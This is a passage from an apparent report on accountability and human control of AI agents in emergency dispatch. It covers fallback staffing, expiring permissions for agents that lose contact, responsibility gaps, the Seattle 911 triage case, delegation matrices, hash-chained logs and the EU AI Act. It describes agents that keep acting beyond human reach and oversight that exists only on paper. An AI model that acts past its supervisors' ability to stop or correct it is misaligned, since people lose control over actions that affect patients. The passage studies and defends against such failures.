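Suppose that lack of practice lengthens each call from six minutes to nine in the centre with four dispatchers. They can then handle about 27 calls an hour instead of 40. After an hour without the agent, 73 callers are waiting and the next must wait two and three quarter hours, so people do not make this centre resilient.

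A backup can be useful without matching the agent. If 20 of the 100 calls each hour concern a threat to life, even the slower dispatchers could answer all 20, provided that something identifies those calls first and the other callers accept a long wait. A person who has not done the task for months can therefore be an adequate backup for a small, well-chosen part of the service. Before an outage, the centre has to choose that part and test whether its staff can handle it.

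### Practice, diversity and deliberate failure

To provide that reduced service, a centre needs tools that work without the agent or its network. It could print the list of stations and available crews every few minutes, keep a radio channel that does not pass through the same provider, and prepare two or three questions that separate threats to life from everything else. A backup that works differently from the agent is better than a duplicate of it. For example, a simple program that sends the nearest free vehicle would make worse choices than the agent on most days, but it would not share the agent's faults if it ran on a local computer with its own copy of the data.

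Staff keep a skill by using it. A centre could silence the agent for one hour of every 12-hour shift, so that dispatchers choose ambulances themselves while the agent records what it would have chosen. Each dispatcher would do about 8 per cent of the work by hand, and the centre would learn where dispatchers and the agent disagree. If the agent is better at choosing, patients might get a slightly less suitable ambulance during that hour. The centre could start with quiet hours. Because these do not prepare dispatchers for a storm, it would still need simulations at full speed.

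In exercises, an agent that gives wrong information is a harder test for staff than one that stops working. Somebody eventually notices when an agent stops, but if it reports with high confidence that a flooded road is open, staff have to discover the error before they can respond to it. Automation bias makes them less likely to discover it. Organisers could start an exercise with an agent that works correctly, give it an old road map after 20 minutes, and measure how long staff take to stop relying on it.

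Woods finds models for such exercises in other fields. Companies that run large websites accept small failures, even in busy periods, because their engineers learn from them how to spot a problem and keep it from spreading. They review each failure afterwards without looking for someone to blame. A dispatch centre could hardly break its live system on purpose, but it could review every short outage in this way. NASA's mission controllers practised teamwork by working through one anomaly after another, though they didn't expect to meet the same ones in space.

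Woods adds that people will not improvise if they expect to be punished whenever it turns out badly. But if every crew acts on its own initiative, crews may get in each other's way. A service could allow initiative and reduce these conflicts by stating in advance which decisions its staff may make for themselves when the agent or the network is down, such as sending a crew across a county line without the usual form.

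### An agent that keeps going cannot be stopped

When a service loses contact with an agent that is still running, keeping the work going conflicts with keeping control of it. If the agent stops as soon as the link fails, a short radio gap can end a search for survivors, but if it carries on, nobody can correct it. In Bristol, the robots kept going round the room, which was harmless because they were only looking at inspection points. An agent that kept sending ambulances could do harm.

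A service can limit the conflict by making the agent's permission to act expire. The control centre would renew the permission every few seconds while the link works. If the renewals stopped, the agent could continue for a fixed time and would then have to switch to a safe default. That fixed time is the longest the agent can act with nobody able to stop it. If it were five minutes, an agent sending 12 orders a minute could send 60 orders. If the agent had to slow to two a minute after losing contact, it could send only ten. The limit has to run on the agent's side of the link, because a gateway in the control centre could not enforce it once the link broke.

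How long an agent should keep acting after it loses contact with its human supervisors depends on the action. A drone might finish searching a street that a commander had already assigned, because the commander has accepted that risk and a few extra minutes of flight rarely hurt anyone, but it should not start on a new district. A dispatch agent might keep sending ambulances to cardiac arrests for an hour but stop repositioning idle vehicles at once, since that work can wait until contact returns.

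Somebody near the machine may still be able to stop it. In Brisbane, an observer with an emergency stop followed each robot, whether or not an operator was directing it. A service couldn't spare a person for every drone, but it could give crews on the ground a short-range control that works without the main network. An ambulance crew can refuse an order that makes no sense, if the service has told them they may. Every extra way of stopping an agent also gives an intruder, or someone using a cloned voice, a way to halt the response, so the service needs to verify who sent a stop command, and do so fast enough for the command to be useful.

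The service must also decide who directs the agent when the network splits in two. The operations centre and the commander at the scene might each reach some of the drones and assume that the other has lost them all. Without a rule, they might send different drones to search the same street and leave a neighbouring one unsearched. To maintain unity of command, the service could require the drones to follow the commander at the scene until contact returns. The drones would then report what they had done before accepting new orders, much as an outgoing commander briefs a successor.

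## Who must answer when an AI teammate errs

A rule about which commander the drones follow also helps an inquiry establish whose orders they were carrying out, but it doesn't settle who has to explain a mistake, or to whom. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens described *accountability* as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. When a fire chief appears before a county board after a failed rescue, the chief is the actor and the board is the forum. If the board cannot act on what it learns, even a long and honest explanation does not make the chief accountable in this sense.

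### One wrong dispatch

Suppose a man calls because his wife has chest pain. He has a strong accent, and the dispatch agent transcribes Hill Road as Mill Road. A dispatcher approves the order after three seconds, the crew drives to the wrong street, and the woman dies before they find her. (The case is invented.)

An investigator looking for *causes* would list whatever made a difference, such as the wrong transcription, the quick approval, and perhaps the vendor's decision to train its software on few speakers with that accent. If a doctor finds that the woman would have died even with the right address, they caused the delay but not her death.

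*Moral responsibility* depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A dispatcher with only three seconds could hardly have noticed the error. An engineer who knew that the software confused street names for such callers and told nobody would bear much more responsibility, even if he was not working at the time.

*Legal liability* is a duty under the law to pay compensation or accept a penalty. It can fall on an employer that did nothing wrong, and legal immunity can protect someone who did. *Blame* is fault that people assign to someone, fairly or not. A newspaper might blame the dispatcher because hers is the only name in the log.

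Accountability can exist without any of these. The head of the service owes the county board an explanation even if the woman would have died anyway, nobody deserves blame and no court would award damages. The head would still have to explain the agent's general performance to the board even if it had never sent an ambulance to the wrong street.

### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

The agent's records, which could include the audio, the transcript and the time of each step, would be some of the best evidence in an inquiry. A language model can also produce a fluent explanation of why it chose Mill Road. But it generates that explanation afterwards and may not describe the process that led to the choice, so the board would have to check the explanation against the records.

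Imposing consequences on an agent is a bigger problem. The board can have it switched off or retrained, which may prevent the next error. But one reason to fine or dismiss an official is to make others more careful, and an agent has no salary or career to lose. Somebody else has to do the retraining and pay for it. If the county let the agent answer for the death, the people who chose it, set its limits and kept it running would not have to explain their decisions.

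### The argument for a responsibility gap

If the agent cannot answer for the error, a person should. But the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes no person fairly can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict its behaviour and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can change its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
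3. In some cases, therefore, nobody has enough knowledge and control.
4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. So for some harms, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while people use them. A dispatch agent may not, since its vendor can keep the model fixed between updates. But a language model can still respond unpredictably to an unusual call, and an overnight update can change its behaviour in ways that no one in the dispatch centre knows about yet. His second premise therefore seems reasonable for today's agents, though for partly different reasons.

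### Four different gaps

In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers four different problems.

A *culpability gap* arises when something bad happens and nobody deserves blame or punishment for it. In the Hill Road case, the engineers may have tested the software on every recording they could get, the county may have run a careful trial, and the dispatcher may have done everything possible in three seconds.

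A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. If the widower asks the dispatcher why she sent the ambulance to Mill Road, she can only answer that the address was on her screen, so she cannot give him a reason for a decision she took part in.

A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of a public body's decisions. For example, residents of a village where ambulances arrive later each month might ask the county why and learn that the vendor treats its ranking method as a trade secret.

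An *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when the people who could prevent it don't recognise their duty to do so, or lack the means or motivation. The county might assume the vendor has tested the software on different accents, while the vendor assumes the county will test it on local calls.

These gaps need different remedies. Full records and a public hearing could close the public accountability gap without identifying a culprit, but punishing the dispatcher would not help close it. Only the culpability gap closely matches Matthias's conclusion. Even software that is easy to predict can leave a gap in public accountability if an agency keeps it secret, or in active responsibility if nobody takes charge of it.

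### Is there a gap at all?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He rejects Matthias's first premise, that responsibility requires prediction and control. In his view, people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as asking for reasons or demanding that someone put things right, and not all of these require that the person controlled the machine. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), he proposes a forward-looking, corrective kind of responsibility.

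One can also accept that premise but argue that someone did have enough control. A chief who lets an agent send ambulances cannot foresee each error, but she knows that some will happen, much as a dog's owner knows that dogs sometimes bite. She decides whether to take that risk and can stop taking it.

Peter Königs questions whether responsibility gaps are a problem even where they exist. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary of this position, existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. A county that explained the error to the widower, compensated him and corrected the software might have given him everything he could fairly ask for, but he might still want someone punished. John Danaher calls a situation where people want punishment but nobody is a suitable target a *retribution gap*.

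These replies are more convincing about accountability than about culpability. It is fair to make the chief explain an error she could not have foreseen, but it may be unfair to punish her for it. An emergency service can therefore accept that Matthias may be right about blame in some cases and still require someone to account for every error. If people still want a culprit, the dispatcher is the easiest person to blame.

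### The moral crumple zone

Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but public discussion focused on these more than on the automation that had left them unprepared for a sudden handover.

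Short decision times make a moral crumple zone more likely because they make it harder for the dispatcher to prevent errors but leave her name on the approvals. If a storm brings seven wrong orders an hour and she catches half of them, three or four still go out with her approval. An investigator may later spend a day on an order that she saw for five seconds and, knowing how it ended, find the mistake obvious. The decisions that left her with five seconds, such as buying the agent or cutting staff, may have been made months earlier in several offices.

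Longo warns that blame tends to fall on the operator unless the organisation assigns accountability to explicit roles. He also notes that operators anticipate how reviewers will judge them, which can make them reluctant to override the agent.

A dispatcher who becomes a crumple zone receives blame out of proportion to the control she had. Operators can still be at fault, as when a dispatcher approves orders while watching a film.

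### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga make a stronger claim than Matthias. They offer a mathematical proof that in some groups of people and AI agents, no way of dividing responsibility among the members can be both fair and complete.

They call such a group a *human-agent collective*. Its members influence one another, sometimes in loops. For example, a dispatcher corrects an agent, the agent adapts to her corrections, and its next proposals affect what she does. The theorem concerns *mixed* loops, which contain at least one person and at least one AI agent.

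It uses two measures of an agent's autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Executive autonomy* is how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and *epistemic autonomy* is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. *Compound autonomy* is the product of the two, so an agent that scores 0.8 on one and 0.5 on the other has a compound autonomy of 0.4.

An accountability framework gives members shares of the responsibility for each type of outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider it legitimate only if it meets four conditions:

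- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability:** no member's share exceeds the probability that this member could have given the outcome beforehand.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They also assume that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it would do by itself, that members have some ability to foresee an outcome exactly when they have some effect on it, and that every loop settles into a single stable state.

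Suppose the smallest mixed loop has *n* members. According to the theorem, no framework can meet all four conditions if every AI agent in a mixed loop has a compound autonomy above

1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

The proof starts from outcomes that depend only on how the members of the smallest loop react to one another. Because nobody outside the loop affects these outcomes, nobody outside it receives a share. A lemma then limits what the members can foresee. If *a* is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, no member can give such an outcome a probability above 1 − *a*, because everyone's prediction depends partly on what the agents do by themselves. The foreseeability condition therefore limits each share to 1 − *a*, and all the members together can carry at most

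*n* × (1 − *a*).

Completeness requires this total to be at least 1, which is impossible once *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. For example, in a loop of one dispatcher and two agents with *a* = 0.7, each member can be assigned at most 0.3 of the responsibility. The three together can be assigned at most 0.9, so at least a tenth is left unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their results on 3,000 randomly generated collectives. They acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes real organisations. Their worked examples of a hospital and a trading firm fall below the threshold, and only a more autonomous version of the trading firm crosses it.

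### Does the theorem apply to a chain of command?

The foreseeability condition is too strict even for organisations without any AI. Suppose two officials leave a district without an ambulance overnight, and each could foresee a 1 per cent chance that somebody would die as a result. If somebody does die, each official can carry at most 1 per cent of the responsibility under this condition, and nobody carries the remaining 98 per cent or more. Most people would say that a 1 per cent chance of a death was reason enough to act, and that both officials bear a great deal of responsibility.

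The lemma also appears to be wrong. Suppose only the members of a loop affect whether an ambulance arrives late or on time, and *a* is 0.7. The lemma then applies to both outcomes, so no member could give either a probability above 30 per cent. But the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, because one of the outcomes has to happen. The mistake seems to come from treating a limit on what members can learn about an outcome as a limit on how likely they can think it is. A dispatcher who knows nothing about tonight's orders can still be fairly sure that an ambulance will be late if ambulances there usually are. A formula in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the lemma's final limit leaves it out. The proof doesn't establish the theorem unless somebody can repair this step.

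Even a repaired theorem would fit an emergency service poorly. In the model, responsibility is a fixed amount to divide, while the Incident Command System attaches it to roles. An official who delegates authority to a commander keeps ultimate responsibility whether or not she foresaw what happened, and the commander still owes her a full account. Both can owe a complete explanation, just as courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of one harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this legal rule and suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions to get around their result.

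A service's chain of command also includes people outside the loop. The medical director who set the agent's limits a month earlier affected what the agent and the dispatcher could do that night, and so did the chief who could have suspended the agent. If their decisions changed the outcome, the attributability condition does not exclude them, so the proof does not show that only members of the loop are responsible.

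The paper's attention to loops is still useful, because an agent and its dispatcher become harder to predict as they adapt to each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' reactions within the same round of decisions, which would also make it easier to reconstruct an error afterwards. The chain of command may be unclear when agents from several agencies work together, and a service should not assume that somebody is accountable just because its organisation chart has no gaps.

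### Seattle's AI on medical calls

In Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, a collective without mixed loops can always assign responsibility, however autonomous its agents are. The Seattle Fire Department seems to have no mixed loops, at least within a single call, because the software only listens and sends a prompt, and a dispatcher decides what to do. Accountability has still been difficult there, for more ordinary reasons.

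According to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), the department signed a data-sharing agreement with the Danish company Corti in 2019 and at first used its AI only to check completed calls. Since December 2023, the software has listened to all 911 medical calls as they happen. When it identifies a problem that seems minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas managed by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response. The usual standards for ambulance response times do not apply to callers on this line, who may wait hours, and the city has not been tracking these waits.

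Reports in November 2026 revealed that a city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 that AI on medical calls could be unfair to some callers (The Daily Chronicle, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, 2026). Her memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but these apparently led to little action. This looks like an active responsibility gap, in which one official recognised the danger and those who could have dealt with it did not act.

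The fire department is mainly responsible because it chose to use the prompts on live calls. Corti must also answer for its software, and American Medical Response for the nurse line. The chief technology officer is responsible for enforcing the city's AI policy, according to The Urbanist, a local news site.

The City Council is the clearest forum, but it can question the department only about systems it knows exist. The department told neither callers nor the public that it was using AI, and nobody reviewed the system under the city's surveillance ordinance. The department confirmed both facts in May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking. By September, council members were questioning the department. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that officials were considering tracking ambulance waits, and KIRO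 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes Councilmember Rob Saka as wanting people involved from beginning to end.

The city already had procedures for this kind of review. When the department proposed up to three drones in 2026, it submitted a draft impact report, scheduled four public meetings, invited comments and needed approval from the council and the mayor, according to Seattle Fire Department's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026). Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a different Corti product, which transcribes conversations between medical crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software and leave it off if they object, but people who called 911 were given no such notice or choice.

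The council also lacks the information needed to judge the system. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard said the department had no metrics to share on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers. Corti had announced a 50 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line, which a department spokesperson later corrected to 32 per cent. Neither figure shows whether those callers got suitable care. To test the 2019 warning, the city would need to know how often callers sent to the nurse line turned out to need urgent help, and whether this happened more often to people with strong accents or disabilities. Neither the reports nor the department has shown whether the prompts treat these callers worse than others.

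The department replies that its dispatchers make the decisions. Lombard said they have "the ultimate authority" over each call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The department describes its approach as conservative, and Lombard promised it would be open about its use of AI in future. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced partly with AI tools, reports that city officials later added that dispatchers are trained to be fair.

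Some evidence supports this reply. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates. They did not, which suggests that the dispatchers kept using their own judgment. But Sayre also credited the prompts with the rise in transfers, so by his account they do influence dispatchers. A dispatcher can explain one call, but she sees only her own calls, so she cannot tell whether the software sends more prompts for callers with a particular accent. If the city treats her final say as a complete answer, she may take the blame for a pattern that only the department could have detected.

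Reports about the case have also confused accountability with causation. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says that the system contributed to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. The suit Beekman describes concerns Pamela Hogan, who called 911 in 2022, was transferred to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She died without receiving care. The live prompts began at the end of 2023, so they cannot have caused her wait. The department still has to account for using them, whether or not they have harmed anyone.

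Experts want the department to suspend the prompts until the city completes a public evaluation. NewsBreak reports that UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, is evaluating the software but has given no date for its results, and that the mayor's office has promised an update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI. Sayre said in 2025 that the next step was to use the AI on more serious calls. If the department takes that step before the evaluation is finished, the council will again have to judge a system already affecting patients.

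## Accountability structures and the law behind them

A council that learns about an agent after it has gone live, as Seattle's did, can only react to decisions already made. An emergency service can avoid this by deciding beforehand who may authorise the agent to do what, which records to keep, and who will examine them. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026) proposes such arrangements for US agencies that work together in a crisis. Samuel, a physician with a law degree, also covers defence and diplomacy, and reports no trial of the framework. Most of its parts would still suit a county dispatch centre, because they concern authority and evidence.

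Greenberg and Anderson's August 2026 guidance for Aspen Digital concentrates on leadership. It recommends that the chief executive or a designee oversee accountability with leaders from operations, IT and acquisitions, and that the organisation issue an AI policy, even an interim one. It leaves the details of records and signatures to each agency.

### A delegation matrix

A *delegation matrix* is a table of the actions an agent may take, under whose authority, and when it must refer a decision to a person. Samuel wants one for each class of capability, showing the legal authority, the lead agency and the escalation route. The matrix resembles the written delegation that a commander receives under the Incident Command System (ICS), except that people have to sign for the agent.

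A county might draw up the following matrix for a dispatch agent. (It is invented, and a real county would have to fit it to its own laws.)

| Action | What the agent may do alone | Who decides otherwise | Who signs the rule and answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an ambulance to a life-threatening call | Send it if the address is confirmed and the district keeps one ambulance | Dispatcher | Medical director |
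| Move a caller to a slower queue | Propose it | Dispatcher | Medical director |
| Send more crews to a scene that has a commander | Propose it | Incident commander, or the operations section if there is one | Fire chief |
| Ask a neighbouring county for help | Request up to two vehicles | Duty officer | Head of the dispatch centre |
| Order an evacuation | Draft the notice | Incident commander by name, or her deputy | County executive |
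| Change a limit in this table | Nothing | The official who signed the rule, in writing | County executive |

The third row protects unity of command, because crews at a scene should not receive orders from both the commander and the dispatch software. The last column names an official who has to defend each limit. Under ICS, an official who delegates authority keeps ultimate responsibility, so the county executive would still answer for the whole table.

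Samuel also suggests labelling actions green, amber or red by risk, so that staff can recall the rules quickly. However, an action's colour would have to change as a district ran short of ambulances.

### Signing a rule or signing an action

Samuel requires a named person to approve actions with grave consequences. The example for lethal autonomous weapons is a senior civilian official, such as the Under Secretary of War. In the county's matrix, an evacuation needs this kind of signature, which the commander gives for one notice at one moment.

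For a cardiac arrest, the medical director signs the dispatch rule months in advance, and her signature covers thousands of dispatches. She has time to study the evidence but never sees the individual patient. Signing a rule and signing a single order can both make a person accountable, provided the record shows which one they signed. A dispatcher who watched an order go out under the medical director's rule did not authorise it.

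Greenberg and Anderson recommend that a person validate AI output before anyone acts on it. This is reasonable for their main readers, who plan and coordinate over hours or days. In a busy dispatch centre, the same rule would lead to hurried approvals that catch few errors.

A named signatory may also be unreachable. Samuel proposes designating fallback authorities for when communications fail and having rapid legal teams record their advice on urgent decisions. An inquiry could then establish whom staff tried to contact and what advice they received.

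### Logs that reveal changes

Samuel wants logs of inputs, model versions, outputs and human decisions that nobody can alter unnoticed. A common way to do this uses a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from data and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry 500 = H(entry 500, hash of entry 499).

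If somebody later changes "approved after 3 seconds" to "approved after 30 seconds" in entry 500, the hashes of that entry and every entry after it will no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the service should send the latest hash to an outside body, such as the county auditor, every day. The auditor could then detect any later change to entries recorded before that hash was sent.

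A hash cannot recover information that the service never recorded. To show what the dispatcher could have known, as Longo recommends, a dispatch log should include the agent's second choice of address, its confidence in its first choice, what was on the dispatcher's screen, and how many proposals were waiting.

### Between the vendor, the agency and the operator

Samuel proposes a second matrix that marks where legal accountability passes from one party to another, for example from a government agency to a private vendor. A dispatch centre could use such a matrix for software updates. If a vendor changed its speech recognition overnight, the matrix could require the vendor to test the new version and describe the change, the dispatch centre to try the new version on its own recorded calls before using it, and the shift supervisor to tell the staff. Assigning these tasks in advance would help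 prevent a gap in active responsibility.

An organisation remains accountable even when another becomes accountable too. A county can make its vendor pay for a defect, but it still owes its residents an explanation. Each handover should therefore add an accountable party without releasing the earlier ones.

In Longo's example of dividing responsibility for a drone swarm, interface engineers are responsible for showing uncertainty accurately, operators for monitoring and intervening, the mission commander for the objectives and acceptable risks, and management for training and procedures. Longo pairs each role with checks such as design reviews, mission logs, debriefs and governance boards. Most of these checks are internal. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, each role also needs a forum that can impose consequences, so a public service should also list an outside body for each role.

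Those bodies need evidence held by the vendor. Samuel recommends giving investigators access through contracts, with protection for trade secrets, and requiring vendors to keep logs and copies of the software. Investigators can't rerun a fatal call if the vendor has deleted the version that handled it. Even with the right version, a language model may give a different answer the second time, so investigators would have to run the call many times and count how often the error recurs. Samuel also recommends building autonomous systems with separate parts for sensing, planning and acting, which makes it easier to find the part that failed.

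### One wrong address under the matrix

Suppose the call from Hill Road now reaches a service that uses this matrix (the details are again invented). The agent transcribes the street as Mill Road, finds it on the map, treats the address as confirmed and sends an ambulance. The dispatcher could cancel the order, but she is watching 11 others. Nine minutes later, the crew reports that nobody at the address has called. She rings the husband back and redirects the crew, who arrive too late to save his wife.

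The agent stayed within its limits, so the inquiry cannot conclude simply that it broke a rule. That night, the shift supervisor preserves the log and tells the vendor to keep the model version. The dispatcher explains what was on her screen. The medical director explains why her rule counted an address as confirmed merely because it existed. This decision turns out to matter most, because the husband's phone had given a location near Hill Road and the rule did not require the agent to compare that location with the address. The vendor explains how often its software confuses street names for callers with his accent, and when the company learned of the problem. Finally, the head of the dispatch centre explains to the county board why one dispatcher was watching 12 orders.

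A panel of a doctor, a dispatcher from another county and a software specialist establishes the facts. The medical director signed the rule, so she gives evidence but does not sit on the panel. The board then judges the explanations. It can withdraw the agent's permission, pay for more staff or discipline the head of the centre. The husband receives the findings, and if he sues, a court decides liability separately.

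The medical director changes her rule immediately. An address now counts as confirmed only if it agrees with the phone's location. Otherwise, a dispatcher asks the caller to repeat it. Samuel recommends reviews at fixed dates, such as 30, 90 and 180 days, but does not assign a task to each. After 30 days, this service could check how many calls the new rule sends to dispatchers and how much time that adds. After 90 days, it could report on a test using recordings of callers with different accents. After 180 days, the board could decide whether the agent should keep its permission.

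Later reviews are necessary because rare errors take time to appear. If a centre receives 300 calls a day and its agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 calls, the chance that it has made the mistake at least once is about 59 per cent after 30 days, 93 per cent after 90 and more than 99 per cent after 180. A clean review after the first month would therefore be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

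### Why trust is not accountability

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a system that recommends protective actions to residents, volunteers and municipal staff during flash floods and heatwaves. Participating municipal staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong, so the pilot logged every recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, who gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

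It is unclear whose trust the 4.4 measures, because Lim's table of results gives nearly the same rating, 4.41, for the 52 participants in a user study, compared with 3.38 for the usual methods. The evaluation covered one municipality and measured only short-term trust. It compared the whole system with existing practice, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the logs.

Even a reliable rating would not answer the staff's question. A timestamp and a model version help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but they do not show which official must explain it or which body will judge the explanation. Staff may also trust a system only because nothing has gone wrong yet. A county board that distrusts an agent might well hold its managers to account more strictly.

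A service could test its log more directly by giving an outsider an old recommendation and timing how long she takes to find out who allowed it and what they knew. Samuel proposes a similar measure, the time needed to produce a full audit trail. Another Climate RADAR rule comes closer to accountability by requiring an operator to confirm citywide sirens and shelter openings and the system to record the reasons.

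### Control that exists only on paper

Lim also lists the design features meant to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and concludes that the design is ready for compliance. The features for human oversight include escalation to a person, change logs and explanations for users. The list shows that these features exist, but it doesn't show that a tired operator could use them.

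Such a gap can open as principles become procedures and procedures become prompts, as Longo describes. For example, a county might adopt the principle that no caller should lose an ambulance without human judgment. Its managers write a procedure under which a dispatcher approves every transfer to the slower queue. The vendor builds this as a box that reads "Confirm transfer?" The screen doesn't show the reason for the rule, and the dispatcher learns that she has to clear the box to reach the next call. Everybody has done their part, but the log of confirmations looks like evidence of human control even when she hasn't judged the case.

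Longo adds that habits at the screen become an organisation's routines. If dispatchers clear the box in two seconds, managers may eventually plan staffing around two-second reviews.

An ordinary compliance check would not detect dispatchers approving proposals without reading them, because every required step took place. Reviewers are more likely to detect it if they compare approval times with reading times. At four words a second, a 40-word proposal takes ten seconds to read, so if most approvals at a centre take three seconds, its dispatchers are not reading the proposals. Reviewers should look at difficult calls separately, since an obvious order may need only a glance. Forcing dispatchers to wait ten seconds would make the log look better but would not solve the problem, because they could wait without reading.

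Reviewers could also replay old cases by showing an experienced dispatcher the same screen for the same few seconds. She wouldn't know the outcome, so hindsight couldn't affect her decision. If she approves the wrong order too, the fault probably lies with the working conditions.

The review should then trace several staff objections to their outcomes. If none of them changed an order, a rule or the software, the right to object has had no practical effect. A year without objections more likely means that people stopped objecting than that the agent was excellent. An unannounced drill could test whether the night dispatcher can suspend the agent and how long it takes her.

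People who did not write the procedures should carry out these checks, and staff must be able to speak to them safely. Samuel recommends secure channels and legal protection for whistleblowers. But the two measures Samuel puts first, the share of systems with tamper-resistant logs and the time needed to produce an audit trail, would not reveal whether human control exists only in the written procedures. A centre could score perfectly on both even if its dispatchers read nothing. Samuel's other measures, such as adverse incidents and public complaints, might expose the problem, but only after someone had been harmed.

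Many services lack the staff to do all this. According to Greenberg and Anderson, more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. One person cannot credibly review a rule that they also wrote and signed. Small counties would probably have to share a review panel, as they already share fire engines.

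### Dispatch under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal force to some of these parts. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls", systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set priorities among them, and systems that triage emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), points out that the Act does not ban such systems, but that emergency services will have to review some of their practices.

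The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what the listing covers. Software that classifies calls to 112, the European emergency number, and routes responders is high-risk. The listing also covers an assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify it, even though a person decides. The software in the Copenhagen trial worked much like this assistant. A wildfire system is high-risk if it triggers a dispatch or clearly recommends where to send staff.

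Software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords falls outside the Act's high-risk listing because it does not evaluate the call. But a wrong transcript sent the ambulance to Mill Road. If transcription is part of a dispatch agent, the Act should cover the whole agent, but a centre that buys a separate transcription tool could make the same fatal error with a product that is not high-risk. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, so the boundary may still change.

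Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the main psychological obstacle to human oversight, which the Act is unusual in naming.

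Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. A dispatch centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is short for an emergency service, since a family may sue more than a year after a death. A centre that kept logs for only six months would start deleting its first records at about the time of a 180-day review.

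The Act also addresses some of the secrecy seen in Seattle. Deployers generally have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

### The postponement to December 2027

These duties do not yet apply to dispatch. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* confirms the new date for the uses in Annex III, which include dispatch. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. This later date may apply to some triage software if it makes diagnoses and counts as a medical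 device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. These delays are a fair reason to give manufacturers more time. For callers, the extension means that centres can use high-risk agents without these particular safeguards for another 16 months, although data protection and other laws still apply.

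Some systems may have longer to comply. Under the 2024 text, a system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments clarify which systems qualify for this grace period. A centre could therefore have a reason to buy its agent before December 2027. A cautious centre would write the Act's duties into the contract anyway, because it will probably still be using the agent when they apply.

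### Rules and standards in the United States

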